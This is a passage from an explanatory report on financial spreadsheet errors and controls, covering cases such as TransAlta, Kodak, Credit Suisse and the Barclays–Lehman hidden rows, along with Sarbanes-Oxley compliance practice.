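On 3 June 2003 TransAlta (2003) announced that it had submitted an erroneous bid for the May contracts. Because of "mismatched bids" in the spreadsheet, the company bought more contracts than it intended, and at higher prices. According to Petroleum News, staff at the company's Maryland office had misaligned rows of data and bid for 15 times as much transmission as TransAlta needed.

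As a simplified example, suppose a trader wants contracts on two routes and values them at $300 and $3,000 a unit, but a slipped row swaps the two prices. The company bids $3,000 for the cheaper route and will probably win every contract it asked for, even if the auction price rises far above $300. It bids $300 for the more valuable route and probably wins nothing. The trader meant to enter each of these prices and quantities, so the column totals are correct and checking them would not reveal the mistake. This is a mechanical error in Panko's scheme.

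The grid operator did not let bidders withdraw submitted bids. Pryor wrote later that month that TransAlta noticed the error only when it learned the results of its bids. The value of the contracts depended on conditions on the grid each day in May, and TransAlta spent the month trying to limit its losses. It also stopped bidding and reviewed its procedures. The chief executive, Steve Snyder, said that internal and external audits had found "an isolated clerical error".

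Pryor mistakenly gave TransAlta's loss as 24 million Canadian dollars, but the announcement was in US dollars. The company's results for the second quarter of 2003 correctly record the loss as US$24.0 million, or 33.3 million Canadian dollars, and deduct it from revenue.

### How much the errors cost

| | Allfirst | Fannie Mae | TransAlta |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened in the spreadsheet | A trader supplied false data | An employee changed a formula without approval | Someone misaligned rows |
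| Money lost | $691.2 million, on currency trades | None | $24 million |
| Effect on published figures | False assets of $300.8 million at the end of 2000 | Equity $1.136 billion too low for 13 days | None |
| How it came to light | A supervisor asked for missing confirmations | Review for the quarterly report | Results of the auction |

Of the roughly $1.85 billion in the three headline figures, only TransAlta's $24 million, just over 1%, was lost through a spreadsheet error. The Fannie Mae figure was not a loss, and Allfirst lost its money because a trader bet on the yen and colleagues did not confirm his trades. It is unknown how much sooner they would have stopped him if the VaR spreadsheet had been accurate, but it could have been years, since he consistently broke his VaR limit by wide margins.

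Reading every formula would have helped in some of these cases but not others. A reviewer who compared Fannie Mae's spreadsheet with the approved version could have found the changed formula, and two Allfirst employees found the diverted links as soon as they opened Rusnak's file. But a reviewer could have read all of Allfirst's VaR spreadsheet without finding an arithmetic mistake, because the false trades were inputs. The same may be true of TransAlta's bid sheet. To catch those errors, someone had to compare the data with a source outside the spreadsheet, such as the next day's trades at Allfirst or the trader's intended bids at TransAlta.

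## Spreadsheet controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 to 2011

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002 to stop executives from misreporting their companies' finances, as those at Enron and WorldCom had done. Under section 404, the managers of most companies listed in the United States must report every year on whether their internal control over financial reporting is effective, and an outside auditor must report on it too. The Act does not mention spreadsheets, but these controls have to catch honest mistakes as well as fraud, and by 2002 accountants were doing much of the work in Excel.

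### From the Act to the spreadsheet

The Act also created the PCAOB, which wrote the detailed rules for auditors. Its first rules on internal control were Auditing Standard No. 2, published for comment in the SEC's *PCAOB Rulemaking* (2004). Auditors had to examine how a company turns its records into published accounts at the end of each quarter and year. This included how staff enter totals in the general ledger (the company's main accounting record), adjust the figures and combine the results of subsidiaries, and how much they rely on information technology at each step.

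The passages on technology describe the kind of work that accountants did in spreadsheets, though they do not mention spreadsheets by name. In May 2005 Panko surveyed finance staff and company officers during a webcast for the accounting firm Deloitte. Of the roughly 800 people who answered, 88% said their company used spreadsheets of material importance in its financial reporting.

The standard required managers to gather evidence that each control worked, and asking the people who ran it was not enough. Managers could not rely on the auditor's checks in place of their own. They also had to document their controls, and poor documentation counted as a flaw in itself. A spreadsheet that only its builder understood, and that nobody else had checked, could hardly meet these requirements.

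Auditors graded each flaw by how likely it was to let a misstatement through and how large that misstatement could be. A flaw was a material weakness if the likelihood of a material misstatement was "more than remote", meaning more than slight. Managers could not call their controls effective if there was even one material weakness.

Panko and Ordway concluded that a company would fail its internal control assessment if even one spreadsheet had more than a remote chance of producing a material error. Several spreadsheets with lesser flaws could together have the same result. Given the error rates that auditors had found in working spreadsheets, most companies that used untested spreadsheets to prepare their accounts should have failed.

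Yet according to a PCAOB analysis that Panko cites, only 12% of audits in 2004 and early 2005 found controls ineffective. Panko suspected that the true share was higher, because only larger companies had to report at first and auditors concentrated on glaring problems. But the rules may explain part of the gap, because an auditor had to consider whether some other control would catch the error. A spreadsheet mistake that staff would find when reconciling the ledger was not necessarily a material weakness.

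The research firm Glass Lewis studied 899 disclosures of material weaknesses and found that share prices fell by an average of 4% right after the announcement. Another firm, ARC Morgan, found in 2004 that more than 60% of companies replaced their chief financial officer within three months of disclosing a weakness. Companies often announce other bad news at the same time, so the weaknesses may not fully explain these outcomes. In December 2002 the SEC began shortening the deadlines for quarterly and annual reports, which also left managers less time for checking.

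### PwC's five steps

In July 2004 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) surveyed 152 chief financial officers and managing directors at US companies. According to Accounting Today's *Survey* (2004), 79% said their company had to make improvements to comply with section 404. Companies had little guidance on spreadsheets. Most judged their controls against a framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations (COSO), a group of accounting bodies. Panko and Ordway found that the framework had only two short paragraphs on end-user computing.

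PwC filled the gap that same month with *The Use of Spreadsheets*, a six-page paper that sets out five steps. An invented company can show how they work. Its accountants keep a spreadsheet of accruals, which are costs that the company has already incurred but has not yet paid. The sheet lists 120 suppliers in rows 2 to 121:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplier | Monthly fee | Months not billed | Accrual |
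| 2 | Cleaning | 20,000 | 2 | 40,000 |
| 3 | Software | 50,000 | 3 | 150,000 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 122 | Total | | | 2,400,000 |

The accountant has copied the formula `=B2*C2` from cell D2 down the column, and D122 adds up the results. Every quarter the accountant types the total into the general ledger. The company makes a profit of about $3 million a quarter.

PwC's first step is to make an inventory of every spreadsheet behind the published accounts. For the accruals file, this means finding it, recording its owner and the ledger account it feeds, and tracing any files that feed it, such as a list of fees kept by the purchasing department. The trade publication Compliance Week reported that accountants often save private copies on their own computers, so the search may turn up two versions with different suppliers. Programs such as ScanXLS, which was available before 2000 for finding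 spreadsheets with date problems, could search a whole network.

The next step is to rate each spreadsheet's risk. PwC sorted spreadsheets by use (operational, analytical or financial) and by complexity (low, moderate or high), and listed further factors such as the number of users and how often they change the file. The accruals sheet is very simple, but it is high-risk because its total goes straight into the ledger. If the accountant leaves out the software supplier, the company understates its costs by $150,000 and overstates its quarterly profit by 5%.

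The third step is to decide which controls a spreadsheet with that rating needs. PwC listed eleven kinds, which Panko and Ordway summarize. In the accruals sheet they might look like this:

| Control | In the accruals spreadsheet |
|---|---|
| Change control | A manager approves any new formula after someone has tested it |
| Version control | Staff use one current file, with the date in its name |
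| Access control | Only two accountants have the password |
| Input control | Someone compares the supplier list with the signed contracts |
| Security and data integrity | The file sits in a protected folder with its formula cells locked |
| Documentation | A cover page explains the purpose of the file and each column |
| Development life cycle | Staff plan, build and test a new version before using it |
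| Backup and archiving | The IT department keeps a read-only copy for each quarter |
| Logic inspection | Someone other than the builder reads the formulas |
| Segregation of duties | One person prepares the total and another signs it off |
| Analytics | A column compares each accrual with the previous quarter's |

Only some of these controls would catch the missing software supplier. Comparing the list with the contracts would reveal the omission, and so would comparing it with the previous quarter's list, if the supplier was on it then. Locked cells and passwords would not help, because nobody has tampered with anything. Inspecting every formula would not help either, because the formulas are all correct.

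In the fourth step, the company compares the controls it has with the ones it needs. If nobody has ever checked the supplier list against the contracts, a necessary control is missing, which is a deficiency in design under Auditing Standard No. 2. If a manager should sign off the total every quarter but was on holiday in June, and nobody else did it, the control exists but did not work, which is a deficiency in operation. The fifth step is a plan that names who will fix each gap and by when. The type of deficiency affects this plan because a new check takes time to set up, while a neglected one may only need a deputy.

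PwC also wanted companies to check that their controls were working. For example, someone could make the same change separately in two copies of a spreadsheet and compare the results, or test whether a sample of cells was locked. Panko and Ordway describe why locks alone are unreliable. Staff at Rabbit Photo, an Australian company, kept typing over formulas in a budget spreadsheet with figures they thought were correct. When the company locked the cells, staff unlocked them and carried on. The company finally replaced the spreadsheet with central software that looked like one but did not let users overwrite formulas.

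The paper left companies to decide which spreadsheets mattered. An anonymous reader complained to Compliance Week that the paper was too general to answer most questions about which files section 404 covered. Robert Kugel, an analyst at Ventana Research, replied that it gave an excellent framework for deciding that.

### The case for testing

Panko and Ordway called PwC's list of risk factors a good one but thought it rested on a mistaken view of spreadsheet errors. The list put complexity first among its nine factors, size halfway down, and testing last. In their view, the best predictor of the number of errors is the length of the spreadsheet, because people get about 2% of formulas wrong without thorough testing. Complexity matters less; research on programming suggests that it raises the error rate about fourfold.

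Suppose one spreadsheet has 2,000 simple formulas and another has 200 complex ones. If 2% of the simple formulas contain errors, the long spreadsheet should contain about 40. Even if the error rate for complex formulas is four times as high, at 8%, the short one should contain only about 16. A company that ranks its files by complexity would check the short one first, which is the wrong order if it wants to find as many errors as possible.

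The number of errors is a poor guide to the money at stake, however. One wrong formula in a short valuation model can matter more than 40 in a long list of office supplies. Length is also hard to measure. The accruals sheet has 121 formulas but only two different ones, so it looks risky if a reviewer counts every formula and almost safe if the reviewer ignores copies. Panko and Ordway also treated the order of PwC's list as a ranking, which PwC may not have intended.

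Their argument about testing is stronger. In a sample of 84 software projects, programmers spent between 27% and 34% of their time on testing, and Microsoft's teams spent 40% to 60%. Spreadsheet builders make mistakes at a similar rate but rarely test their work after finishing it. In Panko's webcast poll, only 16% of respondents said their company tested nearly all of its material spreadsheets, while 24% said it tested almost none. Many of the companies that did test were probably just looking over the results. Only 12% of respondents said their company checked every cell, and only 2% said more than one person checked every cell.

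Panko and Ordway call looking over the results a "whiskey cure", a popular remedy that does not work, like whiskey for a cold. They wanted groups to inspect spreadsheets cell by cell, as programmers inspect code. PwC recommended that someone other than the builder inspect the spreadsheet, but did not ask for more than one inspector. In a 1999 experiment by Panko, people working alone found 63% of the errors he had planted in a spreadsheet, and groups of three found 83%.

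Inspection on this scale takes a lot of staff time. In the same experiment, students needed about 45 minutes to check a spreadsheet with only about 20 different formulas. At that pace, a model with 200 different formulas would take one person seven and a half hours, and a team of three more than 22 hours in total. One round of team inspections for 200 such models would take about 4,500 hours, or more than two years of one person's work. Panko and Ordway recommend several rounds, since each is likely to find only 60% to 80% of the errors. They argue that people who build spreadsheets can do this because programmers do, though programmers' employers budget for the time.

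Inspection also does little about fraud, the problem that led Congress to pass the Act, because a dishonest manager can change an assumption and leave every formula intact. Panko and Ordway point out that spreadsheet fraud had attracted no formal research.

### What companies disclosed

The first disclosures were short and vague, and they acknowledged that errors could get through without saying that any had. In May and June 2005 the software company Sonic Solutions and the manufacturer Modtech admitted, in almost identical words, that they had not kept adequate controls over the spreadsheets they used in financial reporting. The storage company Shurgard disclosed that it combined its subsidiaries' results in standard spreadsheet software that was not designed for the job. Compliance Week collected these statements and similar ones from several other companies.

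Other companies had found errors. At Foamex, a bad formula had misstated the value of inventories. Auditors at Rentrak, a video company, found that wrong data in a spreadsheet had made its costs look too high. Edge Petroleum's error was in a spreadsheet that cancelled out balances between its subsidiaries. If one subsidiary owes another $1 million, the group as a whole neither owes nor is owed that money, so its accountants must remove both entries when they combine the accounts. The spreadsheet failed to remove some of these entries, which overstated the value of the group's property.

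Kodak's case is better documented. In 2005 the company was cutting more than 15,000 jobs in over 40 countries, and its accountants had to record severance pay as a cost before the company paid it. While reconciling the severance account for a British plant closure, they found that the end-of-June accrual was $11 million too high, according to Kodak's *Form 10-Q/A*, its amended second-quarter report. Kodak said in a press release that the whole error was in the severance recorded for one of about 6,000 employees whose jobs had gone that year.

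In *Kodak earnings restatement*, Pryor repeats the explanation that someone added too many zeros to an employee's severance payment, and notes that the employee never received the money. Pryor suspects that someone entered the figure in dollars when the spreadsheet expected thousands of dollars, which would have turned a payment of about $11,000 into one of $11 million.

The error had reached the published accounts in Kodak's second-quarter report, filed on 9 August 2005. Three months later, Kodak told investors in its *Form 8-K* (2005) to stop relying on that report. The correction reduced the quarter's loss by about 8%, from $154 million to $141 million. The error accounted for $11 million of the change, and a smaller pension error accounted for the other $2 million. The original figures had made Kodak's results look worse than they were, and no cash was lost.

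Kodak concluded that it had a material weakness and blamed "a failure in the operation of, not in the design of" its controls. It already had procedures for preparing and reviewing spreadsheets with new or changed formulas, but staff had not followed them. Kodak's remedy was mainly to remind them of the rules. Its chief financial officer, Robert Brust, argued that finding the errors showed that the controls were improving, much as Fannie Mae had argued in 2003. He was partly right, because the reconciliation caught the errors, but it caught them a quarter too late.

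If Pryor is right about the zeros, the formulas may all have been correct, but a cell that flagged any severance payment above $1 million would have caught the mistake immediately. PwC, which was also Kodak's auditor, includes this kind of check under analytics in its list.

When it filed its annual report for 2005, Kodak reported that it had fixed its spreadsheet weakness, according to WhatTheyThink, a news site for the printing industry. But a separate weakness in accounting for income taxes remained, so managers still could not call the company's controls effective.

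Kodak had controls that staff ignored, but the furniture seller Design Within Reach disclosed in its annual report for 2006 that it had not had controls in place throughout the year to keep unauthorized people from opening its spreadsheets or changing their data and formulas. Coster, Leon and colleagues (2011) quote the passage as a typical example in *Controls over Spreadsheets for Financial Reporting in Practice*.

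In April 2006 the company also faced removal from Nasdaq because its 2005 annual report was late, according to Multichannel Merchant's *Design Within Reach Faces Delisting*. Chief Marketer's *2006 Loss Widens for Design Within Reach* put its 2006 sales at $178 million. The evidence gives little reason to blame the spreadsheets for these problems, because the passage about the spreadsheets describes no error and the company attributed the late report to delays in its year-end procedures.

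Leon and two colleagues had earlier counted such cases in Audit Analytics, a database of more than 20,000 public companies. Between 2004 and the first half of 2008, 77 companies reported a material weakness caused by poor spreadsheet controls, in a total of 113 annual reports.

The 77 companies were a small share of those that disclosed material weaknesses. Glass Lewis' *Materially Weak* (2007) reports that 1,208 companies, or 8.6% of all public companies, disclosed a material weakness of some kind in 2006 alone. Even if all 77 had made their disclosures that year, they would have been only about 6% of that total. Judging by companies' own disclosures, the real share was therefore lower.

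But the disclosures are an unreliable guide to how often spreadsheets were involved. Panko complained that many were too vague to mention any technology. A company that blamed poor reviews or a shortage of competent accountants might have had a spreadsheet problem too. Glass Lewis found that 20% of the weaknesses disclosed in 2006 concerned staff. The count of 77 companies is best read as a minimum, and the companies counted may only have been more candid than the others.

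### Auditing Standard No. 5

Companies complained about the cost of documenting and testing so many controls in the first two years. In 2007 the PCAOB replaced Auditing Standard No. 2 with No. 5, which it has since renumbered AS 2201. *Beyond Regulatory Compliance for Spreadsheet Controls* (Leon, Abraham and Kalbers, 2010) describes this as a move from a checklist to a "top-down, risk-based approach". Auditors now start from the published accounts and ask where a material misstatement could arise. They then consider high-level controls, such as managers' reviews of the results, before choosing which detailed controls to test. Only the spreadsheets that matter most to the accounts need attention.

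At the invented company, the accruals spreadsheet would still qualify because its total is almost as large as the quarter's profit, but a sheet that spreads a $20,000 insurance bill over the year would not. The auditor might skip even the accruals sheet if the finance director compared each supplier's costs with the budget closely enough to notice a missing $150,000 before the company published its results.

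Auditing Standard No. 5 reworded the definition of a material weakness but hardly changed its meaning. No. 2 had required the likelihood of a material misstatement to be "more than remote", and No. 5 requires a "reasonable possibility" of one. The SEC notice of 2004 had already explained that an event is more than remote when it is either reasonably possible or probable. Auditors could examine fewer spreadsheets under No. 5, but the test for those they did examine stayed much the same.

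Reducing testing was sensible if auditors had been wasting their time on trivial files. The danger was that a manager's review would replace testing and prove to be another ineffective remedy. While regulators were still considering the change, Glass Lewis objected that less testing would mean fewer disclosures to investors.

Other countries adopted similar laws. Japan's took effect for financial years starting in April 2008 or later, and China's in July 2009. The European Union's 2006 directives on auditing and company reporting became known as EuroSox, though Leon and colleagues note that they differ from the American Act in many ways.

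### Practice at 38 companies

Some advisers had hoped that the Act would drive companies away from spreadsheets. Hussain Hasan of the accounting firm RSM McGladrey told Compliance Week that most public companies should not use spreadsheets as their main financial tool. Michael Heintz, a consultant, said some finance departments would never have asked for certain spreadsheets if they had known how painful it would be to monitor the controls on them.

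Research that Leon and colleagues cite found that 80% of IT professionals wanted to get rid of the private collections of data that staff keep, mostly in spreadsheets, but 60% to 80% of the analysts and managers affected considered them a good solution. Orders from executives to abolish them usually failed.

Coster and colleagues surveyed 38 listed US companies. Respondents could skip questions, so the number of answers varies. Of 23 respondents, 18 said their company used at least as many spreadsheets in financial reporting as before the Act. Seven years after PwC's paper, 21 of 24 companies had no computing policy specifically for spreadsheets.

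Most companies had some controls. The longer version of the survey, which 26 people answered, asked which effective controls they already used and which they planned to add:

| Control | In use | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Folders with limited access | 20 | 3 |
| Formal review process | 15 | 6 |
| Password needed to update the spreadsheet | 15 | 4 |
| Compulsory cell protection | 13 | 4 |
| Independent review group | 6 | 5 |
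| Compulsory use of Excel's Track Changes | 5 | 7 |
| Policy that sets design standards | 3 | 4 |
| Compulsory training for developers | 2 | 1 |
| Auditing software from an outside supplier | 2 | 4 |
| Conversion into a server-based application | 0 | 3 |

The most common control limited who could open the file, which protected it against tampering but did not catch mistakes by the person who built it. Controls that might reveal whether the formulas were right, such as independent review and auditing software, were much rarer. Of 31 companies, only 12 had a documented procedure for testing the accuracy of changes, and 27 had no formal procedure for developing new spreadsheets.

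More than half of the companies had a review process with a checklist, which could make up for weak development. But 7 of 23 respondents said their reviewers had little or no experience with the spreadsheet's subject. In the earlier loan example, such a reviewer might notice a sum that missed a row but would be unlikely to question the choice of interest rate.

The sample was small and largely self-selected. Coster and colleagues posted the survey in LinkedIn groups for auditors, phoned large companies in Southern California and a random sample of companies from the S&P 1500 share index, and emailed personal contacts. They could not calculate a response rate.

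About three-quarters of the companies surveyed had assets of more than $1 billion, and people who agree to answer questions about spreadsheet controls probably take an interest in them. This suggests that practice at the average listed company was worse than the survey found. But most respondents who gave a job title worked in internal audit, and they may have judged their colleagues harshly.

Coster and colleagues also asked whether internal reviews had found financial statement errors caused by spreadsheets. Five of 24 respondents (21%) said yes. Even for a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be anything from 7% to 42%. The question did not establish how large the errors were or whether the companies caught them before publishing their accounts. But if the 21% is roughly right, many more companies were finding spreadsheet errors in their accounts than the 77 that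 had disclosed weak spreadsheet controls.

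## Spreadsheets in the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act dealt with the spreadsheets behind published accounts. Meanwhile, traders were using spreadsheets to design and price new kinds of investments, some of which lost most of their value when US house prices fell. Banks began to report heavy losses on these investments in 2007. Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, went bankrupt in September 2008, and governments rescued many other banks.

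In 2009 Grenville Croll, who chaired the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group, argued that spreadsheets helped cause the collapse. He had predicted a disaster four years earlier, so his argument deserves attention. But most of his evidence shows how widely banks used spreadsheets, and very little shows errors that lost money.

### Prices without a market

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is an investment that pays its holders out of a pool of debts, such as bonds backed by mortgages or parts of other CDOs. Investors buy it in slices. Losses fall first on the bottom slice, and the top slice loses money only after all the slices below it have lost everything. Dealers rarely traded CDOs, so a bank usually had no recent sale price to go by. Instead, it calculated a price with a model that assumed how many of the debts would default and how likely they were to default together.

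A hypothetical pool holds 100 loans of $1 million each. Each loan has a 5% chance of default, and a loan that defaults loses its full value. The lower slices absorb the first $20 million of losses, and the top slice holds the other $80 million. If the defaults are independent, the chance of more than 20 is about one in 50 million, so the top slice looks almost risk-free.

If the chance of default is 2% in normal times but 32% in a housing slump, and a slump comes one time in ten, the average is still 5%. But in a slump about 32 loans default and the top slice loses about $12 million, which happens roughly one time in ten. A model that treats the defaults as unconnected will leave out this risk even if all its formulas are correct.

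The lack of trading also let wrong prices last. Croll quotes a 2007 news report that Merrill Lynch was threatening to sell $800 million of securities it had seized from hedge funds run by another bank, Bear Stearns. Other holders feared the sale because it would set a real price, and a low one would force them to write down their own CDOs. The CDO market was worth more than $1 trillion.

### Croll's forecast

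*The Importance and Criticality of Spreadsheets in the City of London* (Croll, 2007), first presented in 2005, draws on 23 interviews with bankers, auditors, regulators and others who worked in London's financial district. Croll spoke to each person by telephone for about half an hour, took notes by hand and promised anonymity. He also collected comments from an internet forum for finance professionals.

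People told Croll that they could not run a bank without spreadsheets. Most traders priced deals in a spreadsheet and then entered them in the bank's main system. One forum contributor explained that if a customer wanted an unusual trade that the main system could not handle, the trade stayed in a spreadsheet and the bank added a little to the price to cover the extra risk. How much to add was a matter of opinion. Spreadsheets were especially common in credit derivatives, a market in which Croll later included CDOs.

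Croll estimated that up to 30% of the City's 317,000 financial workers, or about 95,000 people, used spreadsheets in which a serious error could damage at least their own careers. Only about 1,000 people a year received specialist training in financial modelling. The large accounting firms and their competitors independently checked at most 1,000 of the most important spreadsheets each year. Controls were fairly good in some areas, such as the financing of new hospitals and schools, where reviewers often inspected models cell by cell, but they were poor among traders and fund managers. Even when professional programmers had written the code behind a spreadsheet, traders and sales staff later altered it.

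Two of the 23 interviewees volunteered examples of recent spreadsheet errors that had led to trouble involving "many tens of millions of pounds". Croll warned that one large, faulty spreadsheet could destroy a company. He compared the City's mood with the faith investors had once placed in Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that relied on complex computer models and borrowed about $25 for every dollar of its own before it collapsed in 1998.

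Before each call, Croll sent the interviewee the title, the abstract and most of the introduction of the planned paper. The published abstract warns of the danger of uncontrolled spreadsheets, so interviewees may have known what Croll expected to find. This is a bigger concern for the two errors, whose size and cause outsiders cannot check, than for the interviewees' descriptions of how they worked, which agree with one another.

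### What the regulator knew

The Financial Services Authority already knew about the problem. One of its employees gave the main talk at the spreadsheet group's annual conference in 2003, 2004, 2005 and 2007. The first two talks included the budget paradox and the account of why staff build their own tools. In 2003 the speaker also told firms to apply the same training, standards and testing to these tools as to other software.

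The 2004 talk listed signs that a business depended on a spreadsheet: several people used it, it processed data, it was used for a regular task, and the user probably did not know the right answer. The last sign fits CDOs particularly well, since there was seldom a market price to compare with the result. The speaker worried that such a spreadsheet could lose a firm so much money that the loss would disrupt the financial system. Losses on that scale had happened before, the speaker said, "though not because of spreadsheet systems (so far)".

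In 2005 and 2007 the speaker reported progress. More firms accepted that they would keep using spreadsheets, and some had bought software to control them. Auditors mentioned spreadsheets more often, partly because of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Most of the remaining problems came from poor use, and firms had little money for training.

In 2005 an official at the regulator also e-mailed Croll about how a spreadsheet error could spread losses from one firm to another. Firms held capital of 10 to 20 times their daily value at risk (VaR), but an extreme event could cost 40 times VaR or more. A firm with a VaR of £10 million would therefore hold £100 million to £200 million and could lose £400 million. Its creditors would bear the rest of the loss, and some of them might fail too. If a faulty spreadsheet showed a VaR of £10 million when the true figure was £20 million, the firm would hold only half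 the capital it needed.

The official knew of several risk spreadsheets that had failed, one because of a complicated formula. One failure caused a loss, and another led a firm to mismanage its risk for a long time, though by luck the mistake made the firm take less risk than it thought. Croll left the e-mail out of the 2005 paper because he saw no clear link at the time between spreadsheets and the spread of bank failures. The e-mail is some of the best evidence he had, because it describes real errors in calculating risk. But it does not name the firms or give the size of the loss, and it predates the crisis by two years.

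### The Jamaican precedent

Croll's historical example was Jamaica, where all the locally owned commercial banks failed in the 1990s. Lemieux (2008), in *Archiving*, draws on interviews with people who had worked there. The banks' main computer systems could not produce the reports managers needed, so staff used spreadsheets to manage cash, decide on loans, measure interest-rate risk and record the banks' own trades.

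Employees named their files as they liked and kept them on personal drives. When a drive filled up and the IT department asked for space, employees deleted old files, including evidence of how the bank had calculated its financial position. If someone left, colleagues might not know that the person's spreadsheets existed. One former manager described a bank that could no longer access its own interest-rate data and had to follow its competitors instead. After the collapse, missing files also slowed auditors investigating fraud. One interviewee found a whole year of a company's data on a damaged diskette, with paper copies for only some of the months.

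Lemieux concluded that poor control of spreadsheets distorted the banks' reported profits and left managers and regulators unaware of the banks' true positions, and that this contributed to the crisis. The interviews support the claims about reporting and oversight better than the claim about the crisis. Lemieux does not quantify any losses or compare the failed banks with others that kept equally poor records and survived. The government also found that fraud and corruption had contributed. Most of the trouble came from losing files, which could have happened with any documents that staff kept on their own drives.

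Croll treated the case as a banking collapse partly caused by spreadsheets, and thought it highly likely that the same weaknesses were now appearing around the world. The comparison works better for the aftermath of the crisis, when, as Croll pointed out, new people were taking over spreadsheets in failed and rescued banks without knowing how they worked.

### Did spreadsheets help cause the crisis?

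In 2009 Croll concluded that spreadsheets had played a role in the collapse, "perhaps even a significant rôle". Mainly, they had let traders quickly design and sell complicated products that rested on bad assumptions. They had also made it harder for banks to value those products before and after the crash, and ordinary human error had made matters worse.

The clearest link between spreadsheets and CDOs was the CDO Evaluator, a tool from Standard & Poor's, one of the agencies that rated the products for investors. Its 2006 handbook describes it as "an automated spreadsheet application" for judging the credit quality of a pool of debts. Croll had read the documentation but had not examined the spreadsheet. The handbook shows that a major agency assessed CDOs in a spreadsheet, but not that the spreadsheet contained a mistake.

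In the invented pool, a wrong assumption about defaults would have produced the same wrong answer in a specially written program as in Excel. Croll described the problem as "critical flaws in their key assumptions" and did not claim that faulty arithmetic had sunk the banks. Testing every formula would not have revealed those flaws. A reviewer would have had to ask what would happen to the price if house prices fell everywhere at once.

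Croll's argument about speed was better. He thought that CDOs might never have appeared if regulators had insisted that banks build them in conventional systems, or test their spreadsheets as thoroughly as other software. The argument has some merit, because spreadsheets let a trading desk start selling a new product without waiting for the IT department. But it explains the early years better than the boom, because the cost of proper software would hardly have stopped a market that had passed $1 trillion.

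He also noted that payment and retail banking systems, which IT departments had built by traditional methods, did not fail. But these systems move money between accounts, so they could work perfectly at a bank that had lost everything on mortgages.

Croll found that by 2009 about 25 departments in the City had installed software to find and control their spreadsheets, and that most of them belonged to institutions that had become insolvent and needed rescue. This weakens his case, because the firms that collapsed were not simply the ones that had ignored spreadsheet risk. But the software may have arrived too late or covered too little to make a difference.

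The US Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to find the causes of the crisis. It reported in January 2011, and none of its ten members listed spreadsheets as a cause. Six blamed weak regulation, poor risk management at large financial firms, heavy borrowing, a lack of transparency, an ill-prepared government and widespread failures of ethics. They also criticized careless mortgage lending, unsupervised derivatives and the rating agencies. Three others stressed bubbles in credit and housing and the fact that many firms had made the same bet. The remaining member blamed US housing policy.

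The majority did come close to Croll in thinking that banks and rating agencies had trusted mathematical models too much and let them replace judgment. Croll had described the same habit when he wrote that a guess starts to look like a fact once it is in a grid. The fault was in how people used models, though spreadsheets probably encouraged it by making models so easy to build. There is no good way to measure how much spreadsheets contributed, and the other causes the commission identified seem sufficient to explain the crisis.

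### Credit Suisse's mispriced bonds

Credit Suisse is the best-documented case from the crisis in which a regulator criticized a bank's spreadsheets. Its Structured Credit Group created and traded CDOs and other securities backed by debts. On 12 February 2008 Credit Suisse announced its profit for 2007. A week later it announced that some of the group's holdings were worth about $2.85 billion less than it had thought. In March it revised the reduction to $2.65 billion, of which $1.67 billion was in its UK operations.

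The bank blamed pricing errors, some of which a few traders had made deliberately. Its UK operations settled with the Financial Services Authority that August and paid £5.6 million. The regulator's *Final Notice* (2008) lists several control failures, including a structure for recording CDO trades that was "overly reliant on large spreadsheets with multiple entries". The regulator thought that this made the business less transparent and hindered supervision and risk management.

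The group's supervisors worked in different locations, and its many reporting lines sometimes left it unclear who was supposed to supervise whom. Different trading books used different pricing methods. Three teams in different places checked the prices, often using junior staff who deferred to the traders. The traders' bonuses depended partly on the prices they set.

The bank also had several warnings. In August and September 2007, staff who checked prices found significant differences but did not press the traders who explained them away. In October they noticed that two of the group's books had inconsistent values for certain bonds, but they attributed this to the different closing times of the London and New York markets and did not investigate further. Some traders kept pricing holdings above the market indices after colleagues asked them to stop. A supervisor finally reviewed the CDO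 positions in detail at the end of January 2008, and the bank suspended several traders on 17 February.

The spreadsheets probably made the mispricing easier to hide and slower to sort out, but Credit Suisse's staff had seen the discrepancies for about five months. The regulator did not identify a wrong formula, and a single central system would also have stored the traders' inflated prices. The traders did not cause all of the $2.65 billion fall in value. Much of it had already happened, and the error was failing to report it.

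About $1 billion of the write-down belonged to the last quarter of 2007, so the profit that Credit Suisse had announced on 12 February was too high. The bank had to disclose a material weakness under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The late correction also led it to delay a $2 billion bond issue by a day and adjust the interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point, or $5 million a year. The traders had been dealing with the bank's own money, so no client's holdings were mispriced, and the regulator counted this in the bank's favour.

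### The hidden rows in the Lehman sale

The other well-known case happened three days after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, so it cannot have contributed to its failure. Barclays, a British bank, had agreed to buy Lehman's North American trading and investment banking business, and had to tell the bankruptcy court which of Lehman's contracts it would take over when the sale closed.

Barclays e-mailed the list to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb at 7:48 pm on 18 September 2008, according to a motion its lawyers later filed, as reported in Computerworld's *Excel error gives Barclays too much Lehman*. The court needed the list as a PDF by midnight. The spreadsheet had almost 1,000 rows, some of them hidden. A column marked the hidden contracts with an "N" to show that Barclays did not want them.

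A first-year lawyer at the firm changed the height of all the rows because some were too cramped to read and others were too far apart. Excel hides a row by setting its height to zero, so this made the hidden rows visible again. The lawyer also deleted several columns that the court did not need. *Hidden spreadsheet rows hit Barclays with toxic Lehman contracts* (Stokdyk, 2008) quotes the lawyer's sworn statement that the restored rows no longer had marks distinguishing them from the rest. The firm sent the file to the court at 11:37 pm with 179 extra contracts, nearly a fifth of the original list.

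The mistake involved no formula and was not visible in the PDF, but counting the wanted contracts before and after the conversion would have caught it quickly. The judge approved the sale early on 20 September, and it closed two days later with the wrong list in place. Above the Law's *The Case For Sleep* (2008), which broke the story, reports that Barclays or its lawyers spotted the error on 1 October.

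Barclays then published a corrected list and notified the companies concerned, according to Finextra's *Excel error leaves Barclays with unwanted Lehman assets*. Its lawyers also asked the court to confirm that the 179 contracts had never been part of the list. They cited mistake or excusable neglect, which US courts accept as grounds for changing a final order.

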